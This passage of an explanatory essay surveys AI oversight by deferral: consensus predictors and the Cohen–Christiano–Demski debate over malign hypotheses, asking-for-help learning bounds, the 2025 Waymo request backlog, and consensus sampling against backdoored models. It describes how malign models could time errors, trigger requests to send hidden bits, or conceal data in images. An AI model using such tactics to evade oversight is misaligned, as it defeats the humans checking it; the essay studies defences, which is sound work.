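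Cohen expected the difference to be in the opposite direction. A malign hypothesis has to compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth should therefore be a shorter program on its own, and it would be an honest hypothesis.

Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program might generate a much longer one and then run it. People are compressible, so the shortest program that simulates someone could work this way, producing the straightforward simulation only as an intermediate step. Arguing that the outer program must be honest if the inner one is would assume the point in dispute.

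They also disagreed about what the ratio counts. Cohen pointed out that a single malign hypothesis with a huge weight is no more trouble than one with a small weight, since one answer from the demonstrator exposes either. Many questions are necessary only if there are many malign hypotheses that fail separately. Christiano answered that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there is room to add 100 arbitrary bits to it, which makes about 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs that are all at least as simple as the truth. Copies with meaningless padding would all fail together, but the extra bits could also give each copy its own moment to err. (Cohen expected malign hypotheses to crowd into the same few moments, for reasons that belong with the question of when deferrals occur.)

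Cohen's main reply was that most of the learning happens before this matters. A typical answer rules out at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth, so the number of questions at first grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. If this fast phase ends, the remaining competitors can all predict the demonstrator but would deliberately err later. By then, the true hypothesis's weight is no longer astronomically small. It is roughly the ratio of its original weight to that of the malign hypotheses, and Cohen thought a number of questions proportional to the inverse of that ratio "doesn't seem very bad".

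This has the same form as Kosoy's count, with a logarithmic part followed by a part that depends on ε/δ. It answers the worry about 10¹⁴ bits but not the one about 2¹⁰⁰. Christiano also pointed out that if the argument that the predictor will rarely ask rests mostly on the fast phase, the theorem doesn't establish it, and somebody should state and prove what makes the phase fast. Cohen agreed but thought it might be hard to do so without simply restating the intuition as a formal assumption.

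Even the fast phase could take a long time. If the true hypothesis takes a trillion bits to describe and each answer is a choice between two equally likely actions, finding it might take a trillion answers. But Cohen's example of an answer was a paragraph of text, which carries far more than one bit. A trillion bits is also only 125 gigabytes, so existing records of the demonstrator's behaviour could supply much of what the predictor needs before it asks its first question. However, those records could not expose hypotheses that match the demonstrator perfectly until some later date and then diverge.

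Kosoy argued that ε/δ should be small unless people really live inside a malign simulation, then withdrew the argument and proposed changing the prior instead. The malign programs in Christiano's original argument save bits on the instructions for finding the predictor's data within a simulated universe. Kosoy's prior would give every hypothesis a large allowance for such instructions, so that saving bits on them would bring no advantage. Christiano had considered something similar and was "kind of scared" of it, because an attacker would need only one such advantage that the designer had failed to anticipate.

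Neither side had any measurements to offer. The travel-agent experiment can't help, because it contains no malign hypotheses.

### Why there may be no last question

Even if someone established that a predictor would need at most a thousand more answers, they still wouldn't know when it would need them. Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that the last question can come uncomputably late. If the hypotheses are all the programs up to some length *l*, and one of them is correct, the best general limit on how long they take to converge is the busy beaver function of *l*. This is the longest running time of any program of length *l* that eventually stops, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

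A hypothesis that takes this long to expose is easy to construct. It copies the true hypothesis while running another calculation in the background, and stops copying it when the calculation finishes. A short program can specify a calculation that takes longer than the age of the universe, and no general method can determine whether a given calculation will ever finish. Allowing only fast programs doesn't obviously help, because a program can spread a slow calculation over many steps, as Demski notes in discussing a prior that penalizes running time.

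Demski concludes that designers can't keep the system in a safe training environment until it has finished asking, because it might need a person at any time. This is compatible with Cohen's theorem, which limits how much the system asks in total but not when it asks. A long period without questions is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator can leave. In the travel-agent example, such a period would mean that the learning was over, but only because the hypotheses are so simple.

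### Asking only about unfamiliar cases

The bounds so far allow hypotheses to disagree in any pattern. Assuming that similar situations call for similar actions can give different results. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees an input at each step and then either acts or asks a human mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all *T* steps. The agent never sees these chances. It aims to do almost as well as the mentor while asking on a share of steps that falls to zero as *T* grows.

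They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so the agent learns nothing about the others by asking about one.

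Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the agent will guess wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 risky actions. If the risk rises within each section as steeply as the proof allows, the average risk per action is only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is less than one in 70,000.

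The risk near each boundary between sections is close to zero, so this example does satisfy the assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for one input on another input reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption holds only if the inputs are described in a way that puts the two spots far apart.

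Making questions rare requires a second assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The loan officer's rule belongs to the class of single cut-offs, which has a VC dimension of 1 because a cut-off can give either answer for one loan, but no cut-off approves the larger of two loans and refuses the smaller. The policies in the impossibility proof have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit.

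A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on particular points. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof needs the stricter condition of a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The loan officer's rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension when amounts can be any real number, because the adversary can always ask about a loan between the largest known approval and the smallest known refusal, where either prediction can be wrong.

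Under these assumptions, the agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the algorithm accurate. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not demonstrated on any earlier input within a set distance of the current one. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. As *T* grows, both the agent's added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

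This agent treats an input as new when it is far from earlier inputs, whereas a consensus predictor looks for disagreement among its hypotheses. The agent would ask about the bookkeeper's new sum if the numbers were far from any it had seen, even if every surviving hypothesis gave the same total. It doesn't need to assign weights to all possible hypotheses, but it does need a way to measure how far an input is from earlier ones, which is a hard problem in itself.

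How fast the share of questions falls depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. In the 2024 paper, the bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the exponent to (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The table shows what these exponents imply with all other factors in the bounds set to 1.

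| Dimensions | Share of a million steps, 2024 bound | Share of a million steps, 2025 bound | Steps until the 2025 bound reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less often, as the imitator did in the travel-agent example. But describing a patient or a power grid takes many more than ten numbers, so the bounds offer little reassurance about the cases the objection concerns. In the one-dimensional case, the 2025 bound allows roughly 32,000 questions in a million steps, again ignoring constants. About 31,600 of these are random checks, and only about 1,000 are prompted by an input's distance from familiar ones.

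The 2025 paper also extends the result to agents whose actions change what happens next. In the earlier model, an agent only had to avoid catastrophe. Here it must also earn reward, it can't start again after a mistake, and some actions permanently close off parts of the world. An agent on its own has no reliable way to earn high reward in this setting. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, it can't tell which is which. Plaut and colleagues prove that with a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. They show that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns high reward in this one, so they needed no new algorithm.

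According to the same paper, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result assumes a finite number of hypotheses and a finite number of possible situations, so the agent can in time ask about every situation.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor to ask. It can follow a policy that works well in familiar conditions, or it can do nothing and receive a reward of zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The model again uses distance from familiar inputs to measure novelty. The agent can learn about an unfamiliar input only by acting on it.

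## Whether deferrals fall on the decisions that matter, and what they cost

A predictor that rarely defers can still defer on the decisions that carry most of the value. Suppose it faces 10,000 decisions, of which 9,900 are routine and worth 1 unit each, and 100 are new and worth 500 units each, for a total of 59,900 units. If it defers only on the new decisions, it defers on 1% of all decisions, but these carry 83% of the value. If a human then achieves 80% of what the predictor would have achieved on them, the loss is 10,000 units, or about 17% of the total.

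In general,

share of value lost = share of value deferred × (1 − *h*),

where *h* is the value the human achieves on the deferred decisions, divided by the value the machine would have achieved on them. The share of decisions deferred does not appear in the formula. The table keeps *h* at 0.8 and changes only which decisions the system defers.

| Decisions deferred | Share of decisions | Share of value | Share of value lost |
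|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| The 100 new ones | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 5,000 routine ones | 50% | 8% | 1.7% |

A system that defers on half of its decisions can therefore lose a tenth as much as one that defers on 1%, although its 5,000 requests would take far more of the human's time.

The right value of *h* depends on which machine the human is compared with. A consensus predictor that imitates the human can't do much better than the human, so it would have achieved about the same on the new decisions if it had acted alone. For that machine, *h* is close to 1, and the only loss comes from the hand-over itself. An *h* of 0.8 makes more sense if the alternative is an unrestricted system that is more capable than the human. Deferring then loses 10,000 units, which is worthwhile if the unrestricted system would have caused a disaster with a larger loss.

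### Few precedents and chosen moments

The example assumes that the new decisions are also the valuable ones. This is often true, because people usually have less experience with rare and serious events than with everyday ones. A hospital may treat thousands of sprained ankles for every outbreak of an unknown disease, and the predictor could learn how the hospital's doctors handle outbreaks only from the outbreak.

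But some important decisions are routine. Pilots land aircraft every day with hundreds of lives at stake, and a predictor could learn from a great many landings. If 50 of the 100 valuable decisions had enough precedents for the hypotheses to agree, the share of value deferred would fall from 83% to 42%, and the loss from 17% to 8%. The objection is therefore stronger for some jobs than for others. The travel-agent experiment can't help measure how strong it is, because none of its recommendations matters much more than the others.

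As Christiano argued in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), a learner may take a long time to learn about something rare, but its ignorance does no damage until the rare thing happens. A consensus predictor turns many of these potential errors into requests, so the requests arrive at that point.

A malign hypothesis could make the timing of deferrals worse by disagreeing with the intended model at strategically chosen moments. Christiano gives two ways such a hypothesis might arise, and calls both outlandish. A search for good models might find one that performs well only because this helps it survive, and that behaves differently once its survival no longer depends on performance. Or a Bayesian predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that the world is a simulation whose operators are about to change its character. In an example from *Active learning for opaque predictors*,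 a predictor gives half its weight to an adversarial simulation hypothesis, which may disagree with the intended model in only a few situations. The human might have to answer only one question, which could concern the most important decision of the year.

### Whether malign hypotheses would spread out their errors

If there are many malign hypotheses, the value the system hands over depends on whether their false predictions fall on the same decisions. Suppose the top set contains 100 of them, each of which will make one false prediction about one of the 100 new decisions, and that nothing else causes disagreement. If all the false predictions are about the same decision, the system defers once, the demonstrator's answer contradicts all 100 hypotheses, and the system makes the other 99 new decisions alone. It hands over 500 units, less than 1% of the total value. If each false prediction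 is about a different decision, the system defers 100 times and hands over 83% of the value.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen expected the false predictions of malign hypotheses to cluster at the same moments, for two reasons. Some moments offer much more influence over the world than others, and the false predictions of many malign hypotheses should fall at those moments. These hypotheses would also share a strategy more often than a goal. Their false predictions at the chosen moment would differ because their goals differed, but a single answer could refute all of the hypotheses.

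Christiano replied that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid acting at the same moment as many others. If a request to the demonstrator is 99.99% certain at the most important moment, the hypothesis does better to act at a less important one, when it is more likely to escape notice. Cohen compared the crowding to price competition, in which firms undercut each other until no profit remains, even though they would all gain by keeping prices up. Spreading out would help the malign hypotheses as a group, because it would exhaust the demonstrator, but no single hypothesis would benefit from doing so alone. Christiano thought the comparison failed because those firms have only one market. If there were more countries than firms, a firm would leave a crowded market for an emptier one.

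Christiano also gave a counting argument, which used billions in the original but works equally well with small numbers. Suppose the operators will answer at most 100 questions and there are 200 competent malign hypotheses. Among the 200 best opportunities for harm, at least one must have no more than a 50% chance of prompting a question. A hypothesis that predicts wrongly there can expect to do at least half the harm available at the 200th-best opportunity. If the malign hypotheses do less harm than that, at least one of them has made a mistake.

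Cohen replied that Christiano's argument gets the order of events wrong. A malign hypothesis's error causes the system to ask the operators, so the system doesn't choose 100 moments in advance and leave the rest unprotected. The two arguments depend on different assumptions about the operators. Christiano's holds if they stop answering after a fixed number of questions. If they answer whenever the system asks, the system is protected at every moment as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set.

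Cohen's remark that requests become infrequent but stay well-timed was a reply to a thought experiment that shows how much the timing matters. Ten billion hypotheses have equal weight, and all but the true one support killing the demonstrator as soon as the demonstrator is distracted. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set has room for only 10,000 hypotheses, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, the hypotheses in the set agree, and the system kills the demonstrator without asking. Afterwards the hypotheses disagree because they support different goals, so the system asks for help, but nobody is there to answer. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes all ten billion hypotheses, and the system asks at the one step where asking prevents the killing.

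If α is low enough, a malign hypothesis that understands the rule can't expect an open error to work. Cohen concluded that it should either give up or settle for shifting small amounts of probability between actions the demonstrator might really take. It might also wait in case the operators later raised α. So the better the rule works, the less reason malign hypotheses have to disagree dramatically at an important moment.

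Small shifts can still cause many deferrals. Suppose the demonstrator is equally likely to take either of two actions, and a malign hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The true hypothesis gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the minima are 0.3 and 0.5 and the system defers 20% of the time. Once the demonstrator's choices after deferrals are included, the second action has a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. On average, each answer lowers the malign hypothesis's weight relative to the true one by only about an eighth of a bit. If they start with equal weight and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the malign hypothesis can stay in the top set for about 370 answers, compared with one answer if it had made a single open error.

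### Control over when the system asks

A malign hypothesis might also trigger a request on purpose. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski treats this as the most serious problem with the consensus rule. The hypothesis can choose when the system asks, such as when the human is likely to answer badly or when asking is itself harmful. Demski's deliberately silly example is a self-driving car that asks when it needs to swerve. Demski adds that every request affects the world, so a malign hypothesis only needs to find a moment when the side effects would be catastrophic.

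Cohen replied that a hypothesis can do this only once before the demonstrator's answer eliminates it. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, less than three typed characters. Several malign hypotheses could try to send a longer message together, but any malign hypothesis with a different aim could disrupt the message by triggering its own request. Cohen also suggested giving the system a one-in-a-million chance of asking at random at each step, which would add some noise. Cohen thought that even a billion well-timed requests could not cause human extinction.

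Demski was not persuaded, and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any output it controlled. Cohen accepted this as a cautious way to choose research projects but not as an estimate of what would happen. A system whose malign hypotheses can send only 20 bits might be safe in a world where one with an unlimited channel would be catastrophic.

Harm far short of extinction is enough to make a product unattractive, though. A hypothesis that blocks a trading system during a market crash, or a hospital system during an epidemic, causes harm through the delay alone, without any coded message.

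An older proposal limits how a malign predictor can exploit the questions put to the human. In Christiano's original version, the system searches for questions on which its predictors disagree and asks the human about them. A malign predictor could then agree with the others on everything except one strange question that causes harm when the human reads it. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* removes the search. The system takes questions in the order they arise and asks the human only when previously accurate predictors disagree. A malign predictor then has to wait for a suitable question to arise, but it can still choose an inconvenient moment to disagree, which the post treats as a remaining problem.

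### Delay and unprepared humans

The 17% loss in the opening example can occur even when the human is as capable as the machine. If each new decision loses a fifth of its value while the system waits for an answer, *h* is again 0.8. The loss from waiting varies greatly. A scientist choosing next month's experiment may lose almost nothing by waiting until morning, but a driver may have less than a second to decide.

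Cohen's first reply to the driving example was that the hand-over doesn't change the outcome, because the system imitates whatever the demonstrator does on taking over. If a person who suddenly takes the wheel would crash, the honest hypotheses predict the crash, and the car will crash whether or not it hands over control. A malign hypothesis therefore can't change the outcome by forcing a hand-over. This answers the charge of manipulation well, but, as Cohen acknowledged, it makes the practical problem worse. If the data come from startled people grabbing the wheel, the system learns to drive as they do, even when no one takes over.

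Demski asked whether the human demonstrator would have to act as if driving all the time, since a request for help might otherwise come while the person was sipping a drink. Cohen proposed that the system instead alert the demonstrator when it predicts that it may soon need help. The demonstrator then begins to act as if driving, but does not yet control the car. If the system defers, the demonstrator already knows the situation, and the system records the behaviour of an attentive driver. The demonstrators could sit in driving simulators, so a small team could serve many cars. Cohen thought that a person given five seconds to take in the situation would not crash significantly more often than an ordinary driver. Demonstrators would receive more alerts under this scheme, since some would be false alarms.

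At 50 kilometres per hour, five seconds is about 70 metres of road. That is enough warning for roadworks or an unfamiliar junction, but not for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The system also has to predict that it will need help. It can do this by testing its hypotheses on situations that may be about to arise, much as the post on good and bad predictors suggests looking for future questions on which the predictors will disagree. The post warns that too powerful a search might bring back the strange questions the scheme was designed to avoid.

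Testing hypotheses on future situations also requires a model of the road. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitator doesn't have to learn how its environment works, because it only predicts the demonstrator. A system that gives advance warning loses this advantage. And if its forecast of the road is slightly wrong, a malign hypothesis could agree with the others about the forecast and disagree only about the real situation. The warnings would then work well for honest confusion and badly for deliberate disruption. (Cohen also doubted that operating heavy machinery needs general intelligence, in which case a driver may not be the best test of the method.)

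Having fewer hand-overs can also save people time, even if each contains more questions. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Hoque and others in which an imitator starts sending questions to a person when its estimated error exceeds one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. This increases the total number of questions but reduces the number of interruptions. If a person needs five minutes to understand a situation and one minute to answer each question, 100 separate questions take 600 minutes, while 200 questions in ten groups take 250.

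Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a system that rarely consults people, because their time is expensive and they respond slowly. Whenever the system needs feedback, it consults a person with a small probability, such as 0.001%. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and uses the prediction. The person can take as long as necessary, and the real answer can arrive long after the decision.

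Giving feedback on only a random sample of decisions removes nearly all the delay, but also the protection that the delay provides. Christiano notes that if a learner gets feedback on 1% of its decisions, a single "mistake" can include 99 bad decisions before the hundredth gets negative feedback. At 0.001%, it would include about 100,000 bad decisions. This may be acceptable when the errors are small, but a malign hypothesis may need only one bad decision to do serious harm. A consensus predictor can prevent that decision because it asks before acting, but someone has to be available to answer.

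A person who seldom has to answer may also lose the skill to do so. *Human in the counterfactual loop* considers an overseer who steps in once a century and has forgotten what to do. The remedy is to share people between machines. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions a day, which would be enough practice. Cohen's small team of drivers is shared in the same way. Sharing works best when the machines need help at different times.

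### Many systems stopping at once

Suppose 1,000 systems each ask one question a day at random times, and each answer takes two minutes. That is 2,000 minutes of work a day. Three people on duty around the clock would be busy less than half the time, and most questions would get an answer almost immediately. If an unusual event makes all 1,000 systems ask in the same minute, the total work that day is the same, but the average wait is more than five hours and the last system waits about 11 hours.

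In reply to Kosoy's algorithm, Christiano asked whether waiting is safe, or whether all the well-behaved systems might block at the same time. If systems have the same hypotheses and similar data, the hypotheses within each system will disagree about the same things, so one surprising event can stop them all. If the systems running hospitals, power stations and delivery vehicles all stop for advice during the same emergency, the pause could do more damage than many of the errors it prevents. Kosoy's algorithm assumes that asking the user can never make safe behaviour unsafe, an assumption Kosoy had said people should question.

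Kosoy's response was to start with a single AI project researching how to organize the world better, rather than trillions of robots under this kind of oversight. A research project can usually wait for an answer, so deferring does little harm there. But this response implies that a large fleet of machines doing urgent work would need something more.

Consensus predictors could have an advantage in an emergency because they can share answers. If 1,000 cars all stop because one hypothesis makes a strange prediction about traffic lights without power, the first answer that contradicts it could eliminate it from every car, and most of the queue would disappear within minutes. However, a broad collection of hypotheses might contain separate variants for different junctions or minutes of the day, and an answer at one junction would not remove the variants for another. Sharing could also spread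 one hurried, mistaken answer to the whole fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis sent simultaneous requests on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025) reported about 130,000 residents, which would be much less than a third of the city's population of more than 800,000.

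Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation of the safest choice from a remote worker. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends the car advice rather than driving it, and the car then usually proceeds. During the power cut, cars stopped and stayed where they were. Fortune described videos in which some failed to cross intersections and others stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo at first acknowledged that cars had remained stationary longer than usual but, Axios reported, did not explain why.

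Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published on 23 December, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, went further, reporting that the requests had overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of staff on duty.

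These cars hand some doubtful decisions to a person and wait, but they are not consensus predictors. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that they compare weighted hypotheses or ask because such hypotheses disagree, and the remote worker confirms a choice instead of demonstrating one. The arrangement had worked during smaller outages. It broke down when one event made many cars ask at once, although most of their decisions that year had nothing to do with dark signals. Stopping was not harmless, because a stationary car in an intersection blocks other people. As the outage went on and officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area for the rest of the emergency, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

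Waymo then planned to change the software, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update gives cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

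These changes to the software would affect a consensus predictor's safety differently. News of an outage is extra evidence. If earlier data show what the demonstrator does in outages, that news could bring the hypotheses into agreement without weakening any hypothesis's veto. Deferring less often on the same evidence would be more like raising α. Waymo's account does not separate the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would come from better information and how much from deferring less.

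## Abstention against risk in consensus sampling

Consensus sampling combines several generative models, such as language models, and returns either an answer that enough of them could have written or no answer. It does not use a human fallback. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir, describes the method and gives formulas for how much safety a given amount of abstention provides.

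The method is meant for harms that no inspection can reliably find, such as a security hole hidden in a long program. It compares the probabilities that different models give to the same answer, without examining what the answer says. In a talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai pointed out that a person can't look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they would have been to draw exactly that cat, but a generative model can calculate this probability.

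### The algorithm

The user supplies *k* models, the number *s* of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of tries *R*. Nobody has to know which models are the safe ones. Each try has three steps:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to that exact answer.
3. Return the answer with probability (average of the *s* lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all *k* probabilities).

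If the third step rejects the answer, the algorithm starts again. After *R* rejections it abstains.

Suppose there are three models, and two are assumed to be safe. The models assign an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.0008, 0.001 and 0.0012. The two lowest average 0.0009 and all three average 0.001, so the algorithm accepts the answer 90% of the time. They assign another answer probabilities of 0.0008, 0.001 and 0.3. The two lowest still average 0.0009, but all three average about 0.1, so the algorithm accepts this answer less than 1% of the time.

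The third model writes the second answer 250 times as often as the first, yet the algorithm is equally likely to return either. The average of all *k* probabilities is the chance that a try produces the answer in the first place, so it cancels out. What remains is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, which can't be higher than the average among the safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and all *R* tries gives

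chance of an unsafe answer ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models.

The bound holds for any definition of an unsafe answer. If the safe models would plant a security hole one time in a billion, ten tries raise the risk to at most one in a hundred million. But the bound is nearly worthless for common failures. In the talk, Adam Kalai guessed that users can trick today's models into harmful answers perhaps 5% of the time, which would make the bound for ten tries 50%.

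Kalai and colleagues also express the bound as a limit on influence. The unsafe models can at most choose among *R* answers drawn from the safe models or make the algorithm abstain. With ten tries (*R* = 10), they have 11 options, or about 3.5 bits of influence. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a thousand answers could carry up to about 430 bytes.

With *s* = 1 and *R* = 1, consensus sampling returns a given answer with the lowest probability that any model assigns it, as in the α-based rule of Cohen and colleagues. But no demonstrator supplies an answer when consensus sampling abstains, so it learns nothing from the question and is just as likely to abstain if asked it again.

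### The price of an answer

Let *Z* be the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, added up over every possible answer. This is the chance that a single try succeeds. The tries are independent, so

chance of abstaining = (1 − *Z*)^*R*.

*Z* depends on the overlap between the safe models. Suppose that two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. Whatever the third model does, the second-lowest probability of any answer is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the two lowest is at least half that value, so *Z* is at least 0.1 and the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^*R*. This bound falls below 10% after 22 tries.

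The simple bound then allows a risk of up to 22 times the safe models' average. The same paper gives a tighter bound, which holds because the algorithm stops as soon as it accepts an answer. Its multiple is (1 − chance of abstaining) ÷ *Z*, or about nine here.

Setting *s* = 1, which assumes that only one model is safe, gives the strictest protection, but a single malicious model can then make the system always abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the others would write. The guarantee against constant abstention requires a majority of the models to be safe.

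Kalai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is optimal for a given set of models, in that any other method must either abstain more often or have a higher worst-case risk multiple. The worst case is over all possible sets of unsafe answers and all choices of which *s* models are safe. With *Z* at 0.1, a system that never abstains has a multiple of at least 10, and halving the multiple means answering half as often. The theorem doesn't cover methods with extra information, such as which models are safe. Without such information, the only way to get more answers at the same risk is to use models that overlap more.

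### Long answers

Overlap between two models tends to shrink as answers get longer. It is never more than their Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities. This bound holds because the lower of two probabilities is never more than the square root of their product. The coefficient is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. If the tokens are independent, the coefficient for a whole answer is the product of the coefficients for its tokens.

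Suppose two models have a coefficient of 0.99 on every token, which makes them nearly indistinguishable on any single token. The table shows the consequences for *s* = 1.

| Length in tokens | Overlap, at most | Abstention with 10 tries, at least | Tries needed to answer 90% of the time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.0% | 6 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 23.7% | 17 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 93.6% | 350 |
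| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.96% | about 53,000 |

The same effect helps researchers tell machine-written text from human writing. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves that, if the pieces of a text are independent, the overlap between the two kinds of text shrinks exponentially with length.

A coefficient of 0.99 may be too high for separately trained models. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) developed the method that consensus sampling extends, and trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a collection of web text. Their averages for a pair of 350-million-parameter models imply a coefficient of roughly 0.94 to 0.98 per token. Even at 0.98, the overlap after 500 independent tokens would be at most 0.004%. Larger models might agree more closely, since this pair agreed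 more closely than a pair with 125 million parameters.

Vyas and colleagues applied their rule to one token at a time, rescaling the lowest probabilities to sum to one, so their system never abstained. Its predictions were slightly better than those of the original models. But the permitted risk multiple grows with every token, and at the larger pair's average it would exceed 10³⁴ after 500 tokens. A bound that loose can still rule out verbatim copying, because a safe model's chance of reproducing a particular long passage is far below one in 10³⁴. It gives little assurance against a harm that could take many different forms.

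Tokens in real text depend on each other, which can limit how far two models' distributions diverge. If two models differ in how often they use a certain punctuation style, choosing the style independently in each sentence would drive them further apart as the answer went on. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model that has used one style in the first half of an answer will probably keep to it, whichever style it prefers at the start, so the difference counts roughly once.

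Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, measured how much a model's output distribution differs between two widely used serving programs, which handle the calculations slightly differently. They used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. At 500 tokens, the overlap between the two distributions was only 0.41. About half of the shortfall from full overlap came from answers containing a token that was not among one program's 20 most likely choices. The overlap also varied considerably with the prompt and with how the programs grouped requests.

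With an overlap of 0.41 and ten tries, consensus sampling would abstain only 0.5% of the time. However, two copies of one model would share any hidden flaw, so their agreement would offer little protection. Models from different developers are less likely to share a flaw, but they are likely to overlap less.

### The image experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. They used 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and three sources. Two sources were ordinary runs of the model, and the third produced ordinary-looking pictures that each concealed a made-up credit card number. They ran the algorithm on the assumption that two of the sources were safe.

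| Tries (*R*) | Abstention observed | Abstention expected | Unsafe pictures returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0 |

Picking a source at random would have returned an unsafe picture one time in three. The expected figures come from the abstention formula. The two ordinary sources were the same model, and the third assigned zero probability to almost every picture they would draw, so each try succeeds about half the time.

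The experiment, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check rather than a benchmark, therefore confirms that the algorithm works as designed but doesn't show how often it would abstain in practice. The safe sources overlapped completely, which separately trained models would not. The unsafe source was also easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of one. Zero unsafe pictures in 30 prompts is statistically compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 12%.

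Another test used random strings of 64 bits, with 20,000 trials per setting. The algorithm suppressed unsafe strings more strongly when they were rarer under the safe sources, and it abstained less when allowed more tries, as the theory predicts.

### The lone genius

Consensus sampling discards an answer that only one model would give, even if it is the best answer. Suppose one of three models gives the right treatment for a new disease a probability of 0.9, while the other two give it 0.001 each. If two models are assumed safe (*s* = 2), each try returns the treatment with a probability of 0.001, so ten tries return it at most 1% of the time. Setting *s* to 3 would raise this to about 30% on a single try, but the algorithm would then accept every answer and provide no protection.

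Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and consider it unavoidable, since a lone "genius" could also be the malicious model. The probabilities could be exactly the same if the first model were recommending a poison. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved. They say it seemed the most elegant option available until a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency came to light years later.

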